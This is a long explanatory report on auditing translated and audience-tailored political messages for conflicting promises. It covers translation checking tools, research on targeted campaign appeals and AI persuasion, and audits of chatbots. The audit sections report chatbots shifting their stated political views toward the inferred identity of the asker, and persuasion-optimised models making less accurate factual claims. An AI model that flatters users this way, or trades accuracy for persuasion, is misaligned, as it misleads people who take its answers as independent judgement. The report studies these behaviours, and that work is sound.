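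In the study of COVID-19 guidance, people also benefited from seeing a table of questions and answers. They made the right decision 76.5% of the time, the best result of the four kinds of help, though their lead over people who saw a back-translation could be due to chance. Most participants were better at approving good translations than at catching bad ones, but catching bad ones matters more to a speaker worried about false promises.

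The method has two predictable gaps. First, AskQE had trouble detecting changes in intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", and the addition of details that the context suggests. The French word "finalement", which hinted at an earlier disagreement between two friends, is close to an added detail of this kind. Second, questions written from the source may miss something that appears only in the version made from it. Nobody writing questions from the American employee's English email would think to ask whether the employee had failed to check the data. Writing questions from the Japanese version as well, and answering them from the English, would reveal the added admission.

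AskQE relies on back-translation, so it may also miss errors that the back-translator repairs. Ki and colleagues thought a good back-translator was unlikely to mask errors, and they used a general system, Google Translate. Oksanen's results suggest that this assumption is much less safe for a system trained on the speaker's own documents. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) applies a similar question-based test to whole paragraphs, which would help when one sentence contains a promise and the next limits it.

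### Detecting contradictions automatically

Other systems compare two texts without using questions. Natural language inference models classify pairs of statements by whether the first guarantees the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction), or does neither. "Delivery vans will be exempt" contradicts "Delivery vans will not be exempt". "We hope to keep the charge at $5" doesn't contradict "The charge will stay at $5", so a model that checks for contradictions should not flag the pair, even though the first promise is weaker.

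*MultiCaption* (Martins Frade, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) tested inference models on pairs of claims about the same picture or video, written in dozens of languages. A pair counted as contradictory if both claims could not be true at once. Even after further training, the inference models found only 52% to 62% of the contradictions in the original languages. A version of Google's Gemma called every pair contradictory before the researchers trained it for the task. After training, it found 97% of the contradictions, and 87% of the pairs it flagged were real contradictions.

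To get more examples, Martins Frade and colleagues assumed that two claims are compatible with each other if both are compatible with a third. This may be reasonable for captions of one photograph, but it fails for the mayor's billing promise, because "biweekly" is compatible with both "twice a week" and "every two weeks", which are incompatible with each other. An auditor therefore has to compare every pair of versions, and also add up promises that draw on the same budget.

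Whole documents are harder to compare than short claims. In *Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (2025), the best general-purpose language model tested, Qwen3-8B, scored 59.9% on documents in different languages and 67.3% on English translations of the same documents. The scores reflect both missed and false detections. Translating everything into English first may make contradictions easier to find, provided the translation doesn't remove them. Qwen3-8B is small and now old, so current models may do better.

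Oksanen also trained a model to read the English and the other version together and report differences, without translating anything back. Training raised its detection rate for planted errors from 19% to 91%, and for weakened obligations from 20% to 96%. It was still poor at detecting some technical changes, and never detected a torque in "Nm" being changed to "N". A simple program that compared numbers and units caught every planted error of those kinds, but it also flagged harmless differences such as a thousands separator. The mayor could use a similar program to check "$5", "2028" and "40".

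The checker did much worse on the Finnish translations that the manufacturer had published. It flagged 20 of 500 passages, and only one of the 20 had a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". Half the alerts came from the Finnish word *tulee*, a normal way to state an obligation, which the checker treated as "should". A city therefore can't use a high detection rate for planted errors to predict how many alerts will be worth reading.

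### Finding text that one version lacks

Omissions are especially hard for an audience to notice. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that readers can see when a passage is left untranslated but cannot tell when something is missing.

Software can look for words in one version of a message that have no counterpart in another. A language model converts each word of both versions into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. For each word, the software finds the most similar word in the other version and subtracts that similarity from 1. A high result suggests that the word has no counterpart. The mayor's whole sentence about vans should stand out in a comparison with the Polish version, but perhaps only "not" would stand out in a comparison with the Vietnamese version, and a reviewer could easily overlook one word.

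Repeated names and common words create false matches in long documents. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) describes a method that reduces them by matching large blocks of text first and then searching for smaller matches inside those blocks. The method scored text affected by an omission higher than unaffected text about 87% of the time in translations from English to German and 79% of the time from Japanese to Chinese, compared with 50% for guessing.

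Published versions also diverge in ways that are harder to detect. For *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025), annotators compared 224 English pages from Swiss government websites with their German, French and Italian versions and marked roughly 10% to 17% of the words as differing in meaning. One German page has a paragraph, missing from the English page, about smartphones sending their location during emergency calls. On the same English page, "any online retailer" selling electrical appliances to Swiss customers must have an intermediary in Switzerland, while on the German page this rule applies to foreign websites. A Swiss shop owner who read only the English might wrongly conclude that the shop needed an intermediary.

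Automatic methods matched human ratings of these Swiss pages much less closely than two human raters matched each other. The two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.65. The 2026 matching method reached 0.19 to 0.35 against human ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, after special training, reached only 0.01 to 0.05, though its correlation was about 0.8 on artificially constructed documents.

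### Asking bilingual people

A bilingual reviewer can recognize a harmless rewording that software would flag, but reviewers also disagree with one another. When five bilingual people judged which COVID-19 translations were safe to share, their agreement was 0.449 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Swiss project, the correlation between the English-German annotators rose from 0.09 to 0.56 after the researchers replaced one annotator's work. A city that relied on a single reviewer might never discover that the reviewer's work was poor.

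Few people read both Polish and Vietnamese, so the reviewers usually can't compare those versions. Instead, each reviewer could write down in English what their version promises before seeing the mayor's original. Knowing the original might lead a reviewer to read the intended meaning into the translation, much as Oksanen's trained model did. Somebody else could then enter the notes in a table like the mayor's and compare the versions.

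Reviewing everything is expensive because a manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers, as Oksanen notes. Automatic checks can help reviewers decide where to look first. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. It ranked 3,000 passages by how much of the original wording a back-translation lost. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth would have caught 67.1% of the major errors. The researchers had deliberately included many high-risk passages, which made the ranking easier. Even so, reviewers would have missed about a third of the major errors, which would be serious if one of them changed a promise.

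### Hedges, refusals and deliberate vagueness

Degrees of certainty are often harder to compare than the "will" and "hope to" in the mayor's table. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite English sentences and used a sixth to judge whether each result sounded more or less certain than the original. When the models rewrote scientific findings as news, the certainty changed in 44% to 75% of cases. When they simplified radiology findings for patients, it changed in 13% to 27%. One paraphrase changed lung disease from a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray to the stated cause.

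Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise a statement's certainty as to lower it, and repeated rewriting could add to the effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A statement that passes through a press office's editing tool, a translation model and a dubbing system faces a similar risk. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but didn't eliminate them. People also inflate claims, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings become inflated as they pass through the media.

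The human annotators in the study agreed only weakly about which text was more certain, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A small change in a certainty score may therefore mean little. For commitments, it is safer to list each "if", "may" and "intend to" and check whether each version keeps, changes or drops it.

Belem and colleagues studied rewriting within English. For translation, *ACES* (2022) tests whether automatic scores detect when a model changes the strength of a claim. In one example, a German sentence says a freedom could end, and the wrong English translation says it "will" end. Oksanen's planted errors test the opposite change, from "must" to "should". Both studies measure whether a check can detect a shift, so they don't show how often translation models cause one. Counting modal verbs in published translations wouldn't show this either, because an imperative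 can express "must" without using the word.

Implied meaning is harder still. *VakyArth*, the test of Indian languages, includes utterances whose literal meaning is misleading, because a model that misses the implication can produce a fluent but wrong translation. Refusals are often implied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) explains that a refusal threatens the requester's wish to be valued and to act freely. A speaker may soften the refusal, delay it or leave the listener to infer it. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that politeness norms differ across cultures.

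Suppose the city corrects the Vietnamese version to "It would be difficult to exempt delivery vans at this time." Some shopkeepers will read this as a polite no, while others will think an exemption is still possible and put off budgeting for the charge. Back-translation won't show the mayor how shopkeepers understand the wording. A model that checks for contradictions may not flag a conflict, because "difficult" is compatible with "will not". The most direct check is to ask several Vietnamese-speaking shopkeepers who haven't seen the English whether they will have to pay the charge for their vans.

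Deliberate ambiguity needs a different test. If the mayor says, "After a year, we will do what is right for the city," the correct answer to "Will the charge end after a year?" is "It's unclear." A version that answers yes or no needs correcting. Comparing the texts can't reveal whether the speaker was vague on purpose, so the mayor has to tell the translators which sentences to leave open. "Biweekly" was vague by accident, and the mayor should replace it.

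### What records to keep

Checks are only possible if somebody keeps the texts. Some of the necessary records already exist in particular fields, while others are still proposals.

| Record | What it makes possible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A dated source message, marked as the original | Deciding which version to correct | In use: EU machinery manuals must state whether they are original instructions or a translation |
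| All published versions, kept together | Comparison by outsiders | In use: Swiss government web pages link to their other language versions |
| Review by a qualified bilingual person | Catching errors the speaker can't read | Recommended by an international standard for product instructions |
| The speaker's approval of each version | Establishing who accepted the wording | Partly in use: YouTube creators can review dubs but may not understand them |
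| A list of commitments and deliberate ambiguities | Checking every version against the same points | Proposed |
| The instruction given to the model, and reasons for intended changes | Tracing a change to the speaker, an intermediary or the model | Proposed |

In Oksanen's study, which also describes the machinery rules and the review standard, records were missing and nobody could tell which language each manual was first written in. A Finnish manual might come from an English translation of a Dutch original, so an error in the English could have reached the Finnish too. Translators may also add a sentence on purpose after feedback from local customers. A program that compares the texts can't distinguish such an addition from a mistake, but a note from the translator could show that it was deliberate.

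The records also need updating. Wastl and colleagues attribute the differences between Swiss pages partly to updates made in one language but not another. If the mayor later raises the charge to $6 and staff change only the English page, three previously accurate translations will be wrong. Storing the date of each version would make the mismatch easy to find.

Oksanen proposes, but hasn't tested, a workflow in which software checks every passage and a competent translator examines each alert. Passages without an alert would still need review, and reviewers might skim them because the software found nothing wrong. The approval record for the mayor's statement would need to include the table of differences as well as the final texts. If the mayor saw that commuters and retirees had received incompatible billing promises and published both anyway, the record would show that the mayor knew about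 the conflict when publishing them.

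## How audiences respond to tailored messages

A mayor who knowingly publishes incompatible promises presumably expects to gain votes. Whether this works depends on how much each audience likes its own version and how people react if they see a version meant for someone else.

### Why private messages can win an election

*Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2024) models the incentive mathematically. A challenger runs against the status quo. Policies are points on a line from −1 to 1, with the status quo at 0, and only the challenger knows their own policy, *x*. Each voter has an ideal policy, *v*, and their dislike of any other policy equals the square of its distance from *v*. A voter's gain from choosing the challenger is therefore *v*² − (*v* − *x*)², which simplifies to 2*vx* − *x*². A voter who isn't sure of *x* averages this gain over the policies that still seem possible and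 chooses the challenger if the average is at least zero.

The challenger may be vague but can't say anything false. For example, the challenger may say "My policy is between −0.4 and 0.2" if that is true, even when they know the exact figure. All voters hear the same message in a public campaign, while each group hears only its own message in a targeted one.

A public message can't win over voters on both sides of the status quo. Because everyone hears the same message, everyone expects the same policy on average. The −*x*² part of the formula always counts against the challenger, so 2*vx* must be positive on average to make up for it. To be won over, a voter must therefore expect a policy on their own side of the status quo, which is impossible for voters on both sides when they share the same expectation.

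Private messages get around this. Suppose the city with the $5 driving charge holds an election, and a challenger plans to change the amount. Voters form three equal groups, and the challenger needs the support of two to win. Drivers would like a $4 charge, clean-air campaigners would like $7, and the remaining residents are happy with $5. Voters think the planned charge is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10. The figures come from Titova's example, converted into dollars.

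The challenger tells drivers that the plan is "between $3 and $6" and tells campaigners that it is "between $3 and $9", each whenever that is true. Otherwise, the challenger says only "between $0 and $10". The squared distance between the current $5 charge and a driver's preferred $4 is (5 − 4)² = 1, and the average for plans between $3 and $6 is also 1. For a campaigner, the current charge and the plans between $3 and $9 both give 4. Voters who hear their group's narrower range are therefore indifferent, and they vote for the challenger because Titova assumes that ties go the challenger's way.

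| Planned charge | Drivers hear | Campaigners hear | Result | Groups that would prefer $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0 to $10 | $0 to $10 | Loses | All three |
| $4 | $3 to $6 | $3 to $9 | Wins | Campaigners, remaining residents |
| $5.50 | $3 to $6 | $3 to $9 | Wins | Drivers, remaining residents |
| $8 | $0 to $10 | $3 to $9 | Loses | Drivers, remaining residents |

The challenger wins whenever the plan is between $3 and $6, a 30% chance, compared with no chance in a public campaign. Each time the challenger wins, two of the three groups get a charge they like less than a $5 one. If drivers and campaigners compared messages, both would know that the plan was between $3 and $6. Campaigners would then expect a charge of about $4.50, which is less than drivers already pay, and would vote no.

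Both messages are true, and a $4 charge would be consistent with both, so a check for contradictions would find none. The voters are not gullible either, since drivers who hear only "$0 to $10" correctly infer that they would dislike the plan. The challenger wins because each group lacks information that the other has.

Polarization helps the challenger. If campaigners come to want a charge of $7.50 instead of $7, they dislike the current charge more and will accept a wider range of plans, which raises the challenger's chance of winning to about 34%.

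The result depends on several assumptions. Voters must be able to trust that the messages are true, because private messages lose their advantage if the challenger can claim anything. Targeting also helps only when the challenger needs support from groups that want opposite things. Voters must care about which side they support rather than reason about when their own vote would decide the election. If the electorate were one driver and one campaigner, and the challenger needed both, each would realize that their vote mattered only if the other had also said yes. Since the two want opposite things, that yes would be a warning sign, and targeting would lose its advantage. Titova considers such reasoning less likely in large elections. In the model, only the challenger targets voters. If two equally well-equipped candidates did so, they would probably end up revealing everything.

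Titova's remedy is to publish all the ads during the campaign. Facebook released 1,433 targeted ads from Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, but only in July 2018, two years after the referendum.

### What outsiders do when they see the message

Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, tested what happens when people outside the targeted group see an appeal. In October 2010 they described a fictional congressional candidate to 2,500 Americans. Some read that he was a Republican and others that he was a Democrat. All read that he had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" one group (the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives). They then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100. The researchers left out the people who weren't sure, about a third of the total.

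Williams scored near 50 when he promised to work for the middle class, but only about 30 for most of the narrower appeals. Members of the narrower groups usually didn't prefer an appeal to their own group over the one to the middle class. The exception was born-again Christians, whose support rose by more than 20 points when a Republican Williams promised to work for religious conservatives. The same promise lost him about 30 points among everyone else. At those rates, the loss from three other people who hear the promise cancels the gain from four born-again Christians.

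The findings for Latinos and union members are less certain. Each group made up about 7% of the sample and was split across eight versions of the description, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. Hersh and Schaffner ran further experiments and concluded in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013) that voters rarely prefer targeted appeals to general ones. They also found that voters who see an appeal to a group they don't belong to, called "mistargeted" voters, penalize the candidate enough to erase the gains from targeting.

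This penalty is for favoring another group, not for duplicity. Williams's promise to work hard for unions didn't conflict with anything else he had said, and nobody in the 2010 experiment learned that he had told another group the opposite. Learning that might hurt a candidate more, but testing it would require a separate experiment.

In *The Effects of Targeted Campaign Messages on Candidate Evaluations*, Kang (2024) gave 1,137 American adults different sets of messages from one fictional Senate candidate. The messages were based on a real campaign's emails and television ads. People's views of the candidate depended on which messages they received, and messages meant for other voters could help the candidate as well as hurt. A leak therefore does not always hurt the candidate, since some voters may like what the candidate tells a different audience.

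### The same advertisement in two languages

The Republican Party's English and Spanish responses to President Obama in 2016 differed in speaker and content as well as language, so nobody could tell which difference moved voters. Flores and Coppock (2018), in *Do Bilinguals Respond More Favorably to Candidate Advertisements*, used nearly identical ads that three candidates had recorded in both languages, in their own voices. The candidates were Jeb Bush, a Republican running for president, and two candidates for Congress, the Democrat Filemon Vela and the Republican Mike Coffman. The researchers randomly chose which version each participant saw.

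| Change in support when the ad was in Spanish | Bilingual Latinos | People who spoke only English |
|---|---|---|
| Bush | +4.9 points | Not tested |
| Vela | +4.9 points | −2.0 points (could be chance) |
| Coffman | +0.3 points (could be chance) | −18.7 points |

Bush's ad went to 1,862 bilinguals, and the other two ads went to 1,681 bilinguals and 1,344 people who spoke only English. Vela didn't clearly lose votes among the English-only speakers, but the share who thought he cared about people like them fell by 15 percentage points. These losses combine the effect of hearing Spanish with the effect of not understanding what the candidate said.

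Even these carefully matched ads differ slightly. In English, Vela says his parents taught him to be honest, work hard and do what's right, but the Spanish ad omits this line. Coffman promises in English to hold Hillary Clinton "accountable every step of the way", but in Spanish he promises to make her administration tell the truth. Neither change seems likely to explain a gap of 5 or 19 points. The language of the survey may have mattered more, because bilinguals who answered in Spanish were 7.3 points more likely to support Vela, whichever ad they had seen.

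Flores and Coppock then asked when a Spanish ad is worth the risk. They supposed that it gains a candidate 5 points among bilinguals and loses 15 among English speakers who see it. If bilinguals make up 20% of the electorate, the ad gains 5 × 0.2 = 1 point overall. If every English speaker sees it, it also loses 15 × 0.8 = 12 points. The candidate therefore breaks even if one in 12 English speakers sees the ad, and loses support if more do.

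AI dubbing reduces that risk, because few English speakers would hear the Spanish soundtrack. It also lets candidates who know no Spanish address bilingual voters in Spanish, though it is uncertain whether they would get the same reward. Flores and Coppock believe that bilinguals saw the use of Spanish as a sign of affinity with Latinos, and suggest that Bush may have seemed more authentic than Coffman. But all three candidates spoke excellent Spanish. Viewers have less reason to infer any affinity if they know that software supplied the voice. If they don't know, they may think the candidate speaks Spanish, like the New Yorkers who thought their mayor spoke Mandarin, and reward a skill the candidate lacks.

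### Choosing the right ad for each voter

Targeting worked better in a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues, which MIT News' *Study* describes. The first stage, with more than 23,000 participants, tested many video ads, some for an immigration bill and others for a universal basic income. A machine-learning model used the results to predict which ad would work best on each kind of person. In the second stage, more than 5,000 participants saw either basic facts about the policy, the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, or the ad the model had picked for them.

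Choosing an ad by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Using more characteristics, up to four, added no further benefit. The advantage varied widely between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that targeting is often a good idea but is "clearly not mind control".

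All the ads for a given policy supported that policy, so targeting changed which argument people saw but not what the campaign was committing to. The benefit also depended on first testing the ads on thousands of people. A campaign that asks a language model to guess what would appeal to a 60-year-old Democrat skips that testing.

### What personal data adds to AI messages

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues while participants waited. Some messages drew on the participant's real demographic and political details, some on false details, and some on none.

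Messages that GPT-4 tailored using real details about the reader moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points on average, and generic messages moved it by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages based on false details moved it by 3.12 points, clearly less than the generic ones. On sanctions against China, the generic message moved opinion by 11.94 points, clearly more than the 7.29 points for the accurately tailored one. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader made no clear difference.

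Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best case for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may be wrong about what some groups believe. It may also reduce a varied group to its most common opinion and produce messages that feel like stereotypes. Readers of the tailored messages were 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written them, which fits the last explanation, though the difference is small.

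Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than a generic message. They ran two experiments with GPT-4, one about immigration with 1,862 participants and one about teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Participants received a generic message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of conversation, and all four moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points.

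The largest test of tailoring is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers gave some models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on such information plus nine personal details, such as age and party. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1 point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive.

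Other researchers have found that personalization works. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that, across four studies, ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological traits changed attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports consistent but small benefits from matching political ads to personality, also across four studies.

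A correction has weakened the most widely quoted result in favor of personalization. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either a human or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. The odds that a person moved toward the opponent's view were 81% higher with a personalized GPT-4 than with a human who had no such information. Because that comparison changes both the debater and the information available, isolating the effect of personalization requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original article reported that difference as significant, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a calculation error. The odds were 49% higher when GPT-4 had the information, but the plausible range runs from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the experiment can't establish that the information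 helped.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare tailored messages with different things. The personality study compared ads that suited a person with ads that suited them less well, so a gap could mean that the right message helps or that the wrong one hurts. Hackenburg and Margetts also tested a generic message, and found that false tailoring hurt while accurate tailoring gave no clear benefit.

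*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, supports this explanation. Wrongly personalized appeals did worst in both of its studies. Correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. People may stop reading an appeal that seems meant for somebody else, much as Hersh and Schaffner's respondents disliked a candidate who courted another group.

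*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the same problem in research on chatbots. In three experiments where every participant received personalized answers, personalization looked like the most effective strategy. That advantage did not hold up in a fourth experiment, which included people who received answers that weren't personalized.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much people's opinions changed. In the personality study, people rated how persuasive they found an ad, and a voter can rate an ad highly for its style without changing their mind. The study's estimate that better matching would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000 comes from a simulation that counted everyone above the midpoint of that scale as persuaded.

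Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they would probably have missed the 0.43-point benefit that Hackenburg and colleagues found with a far larger sample. Both results are compatible with tailoring having a small advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalization, so its overall estimates don't establish whether personalization makes messages more persuasive.

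Better data or better models could still change the answer. Claude and ChatGPT can store memories about a user, which may reveal far more than nine details on a form. The models in these experiments are also well behind today's best, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a minimum for what models could do.

### Whether exposure deters duplicity

The mistargeting penalty should discourage candidates from making a narrow appeal if they expect outsiders to see it. But it gives candidates who can hide the appeal a reason to hide it rather than drop it. Hersh and Schaffner cite research by Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields, who found that candidates in the 2004 presidential campaign raised divisive issues more often in targeted mail than in television ads, as cautious candidates would.

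The risk of exposure therefore deters candidates from telling groups different things only if exposure is likely and would come before the vote. A public archive makes exposure more likely, but someone still has to read the ads and tell the voters concerned. In the example of the driving charge, campaigners need to learn what the challenger told drivers, not just that the challenger targeted them.

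Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political ads matched to people's personalities. In three studies, the warnings did not remove the ads' persuasive advantage. People who see such a warning learn that somebody chose the ad for them, but not what other people saw.

### Conversations that nobody else sees

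Private conversations with a campaign's bot remove most of the remaining risk for a candidate who tells different groups different things, because they leave no ad to archive and the wrong voter is very unlikely to see them. In Flores and Coppock's calculation, the share of outsiders who see the message falls almost to zero, and the penalty falls with it. In Titova's model, the challenger could treat every voter as a separate group.

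Conversation can also be more persuasive than a written message. In the British experiments, talking with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it, and talking with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage, perhaps because they chose two divisive issues on which Americans already had firm views. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations also have sizable effects on what people do.

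The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A voter texting with a bot has to notice a false figure without help, while at a public meeting someone else in the audience might challenge it.

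The small benefit of personalization is more reassuring, since an honest candidate who gave every voter the same arguments would apparently lose only about half a point. However, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each model a position to defend and let it adapt only how it argued. They didn't test a bot that also adapted the candidate's promises. Doing so could gain a candidate much more support, since born-again Christians' support for Williams rose by more than 20 points when a single promise changed.

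A voter can save the conversation and show it to others, which gives a campaign some reason to be careful. But if the bot promises a driver that it will scrap the $5 charge and promises a campaigner that it will keep it, the driver's transcript looks honest until someone finds the campaigner's.

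## Tests that change only who the user appears to be

A researcher can test whether a chatbot tells a driver one thing and a clean-air campaigner another by posing as each in separate conversations, asking the same question and comparing the answers. Most tests of this kind use general-purpose chatbots, which no campaign has instructed, so any tailoring comes from the model.

The conversations differ only in the identity cue, which is anything that indicates who the user is, such as a stated party affiliation, a word one political side prefers, an earlier conversation or the language of the question. The researcher then measures how much the answer changes.

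Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so a single pair of answers proves little. Suppose a model supports the city's $5 driving charge in 70 of 100 conversations with campaigners and 40 of 100 with drivers. If repeated batches of 100 conversations with campaigners each produce between 65 and 75 supportive answers, chance probably doesn't explain the 30-point gap.

Whether the difference between the answers is a fault depends on the question. A driver and a cyclist who ask how the charge will affect them should get different answers, but they should get the same answer if they ask whether it reduces pollution.

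### A conservative asker

Political audits of chatbots usually use a questionnaire that doesn't say who is asking, and they usually place the models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) suspected that the scores partly reflect what the models infer about the asker. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, they collected 30,990 responses in April 2026 from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

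Most of the questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, so the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered them. They compared the models with each party using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to change, and how far along the scale, to turn one set into another. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy. If the model answers "support", 20% of the Democrats' answers and 70% of the Republicans' would have to change to match it, so the model is closer to the Democrats. If it answers "oppose", the figures are 80% and 30%, so it is closer to the Republicans.

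The main comparison used the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most. In one condition, each question followed the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Other conditions presented the asker as a progressive Democrat or a university researcher auditing AI.

| Stated asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
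|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| AI audit researcher | Within 5 points of the figure for no stated asker |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative cue lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and switched all six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. The models could reply only by choosing an option, so the change can't be in tone or emphasis.

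Measured by Wasserstein distance, the conservative cue moved the models about eight times as far toward the asker as the progressive cue did. This is partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on 77% of the questions can move only 23 percentage points further toward them, but 77 points away.

Törnberg and Schimmel also considered whether the models were treating the user's stated identity as an instruction. A user who writes "As a beginner, I want your advice" is asking for simple advice, and a model might similarly take "As a conservative Republican" as a request for a conservative answer. The researchers accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but not all of it. The models furthest to the left without a cue moved furthest to the right with one, and the researchers would expect a model with firm views to resist. This is weak evidence, because there were only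 six models, and models that are good at playing roles could produce the same pattern. Even if a model is following an instruction, the user asked for the model's view, so a Republican who receives a Republican answer may still believe that an independent source agrees with them.

### Who asks an anonymous question

If a model adjusts to its audience, a question that doesn't say who is asking may not be neutral, because the model can still respond to signs of who wrote it. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models who was probably giving them the questionnaire, and 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format.

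They then took the 30 most divisive questions and asked each model which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models chose the Democrat-favored option 75% of the time. The figure was 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit measures a model's response to an imagined academic as well as its own tendencies.

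This is a good reason not to treat one audit score as a model's fixed politics, but a less convincing explanation of why the scores lean left. The researchers also presented the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework. The first two moved the answers slightly to the right, by about 7% as much as the conservative cue did, and the student made almost no difference. If the models had leaned left mainly to please an academic, presenting the asker as an ordinary American should have changed their answers much more. As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, models' accounts of what an asker wants may also have little to do with how they produce their answers.

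People also answer some questions differently depending on who interviews them. Pollsters deal with this by varying the interviewers and reporting the difference, and Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors do the same.

### Loaded words, premises and biographies

Few people state their party before asking a question, but many reveal it through their choice of words. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) presents POLI-SHIFT, a test designed to separate the effects of a user's terms, assumptions and biography. It covers ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, though not every topic in every country.

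They tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Cohere's Command A, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Falcon 3 10B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.6 27B. They also tested three closed models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some of these are much newer than the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They scored each answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. Averaged over all ten models, the answers differed by 0.74 points in the direction of the user's vocabulary. Sometimes changing the words reversed which side the model took.

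| Pairs in which the model changed sides | Multiple choice | Written answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

Closed models seem to do better on average in the table, but they differ widely. GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. Luna therefore behaved much like an open-weight model on this test, and a buyer would learn more from its score than from knowing that it is closed.

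A loaded word can also change the question slightly. "Illegal" draws attention to a broken law, so a careful person might answer the two versions differently too. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept this and treat the word's associations as part of what they are testing. The choice of term had the largest average effect on questions about Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and the smallest on immigration (0.28).

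Changing a question's premise had a larger effect than changing its terms, averaging 1.14 points. One question in a pair might mention the pressure that immigration puts on public services, and the other its contribution to economic growth. The effect was especially large in written answers, where it reached 2.21 points for Mistral Large.

The multiple-choice figures for premises should be read with more caution, because a model can agree with both statements without contradicting itself. Immigration can strain hospitals and help the economy at the same time. A model that answers "agree" to both gets 4 on the statement favoring immigration and 2 on the one opposing it, because the researchers reverse the scale for the opposing statement. Its compatible answers therefore count as a two-point difference.

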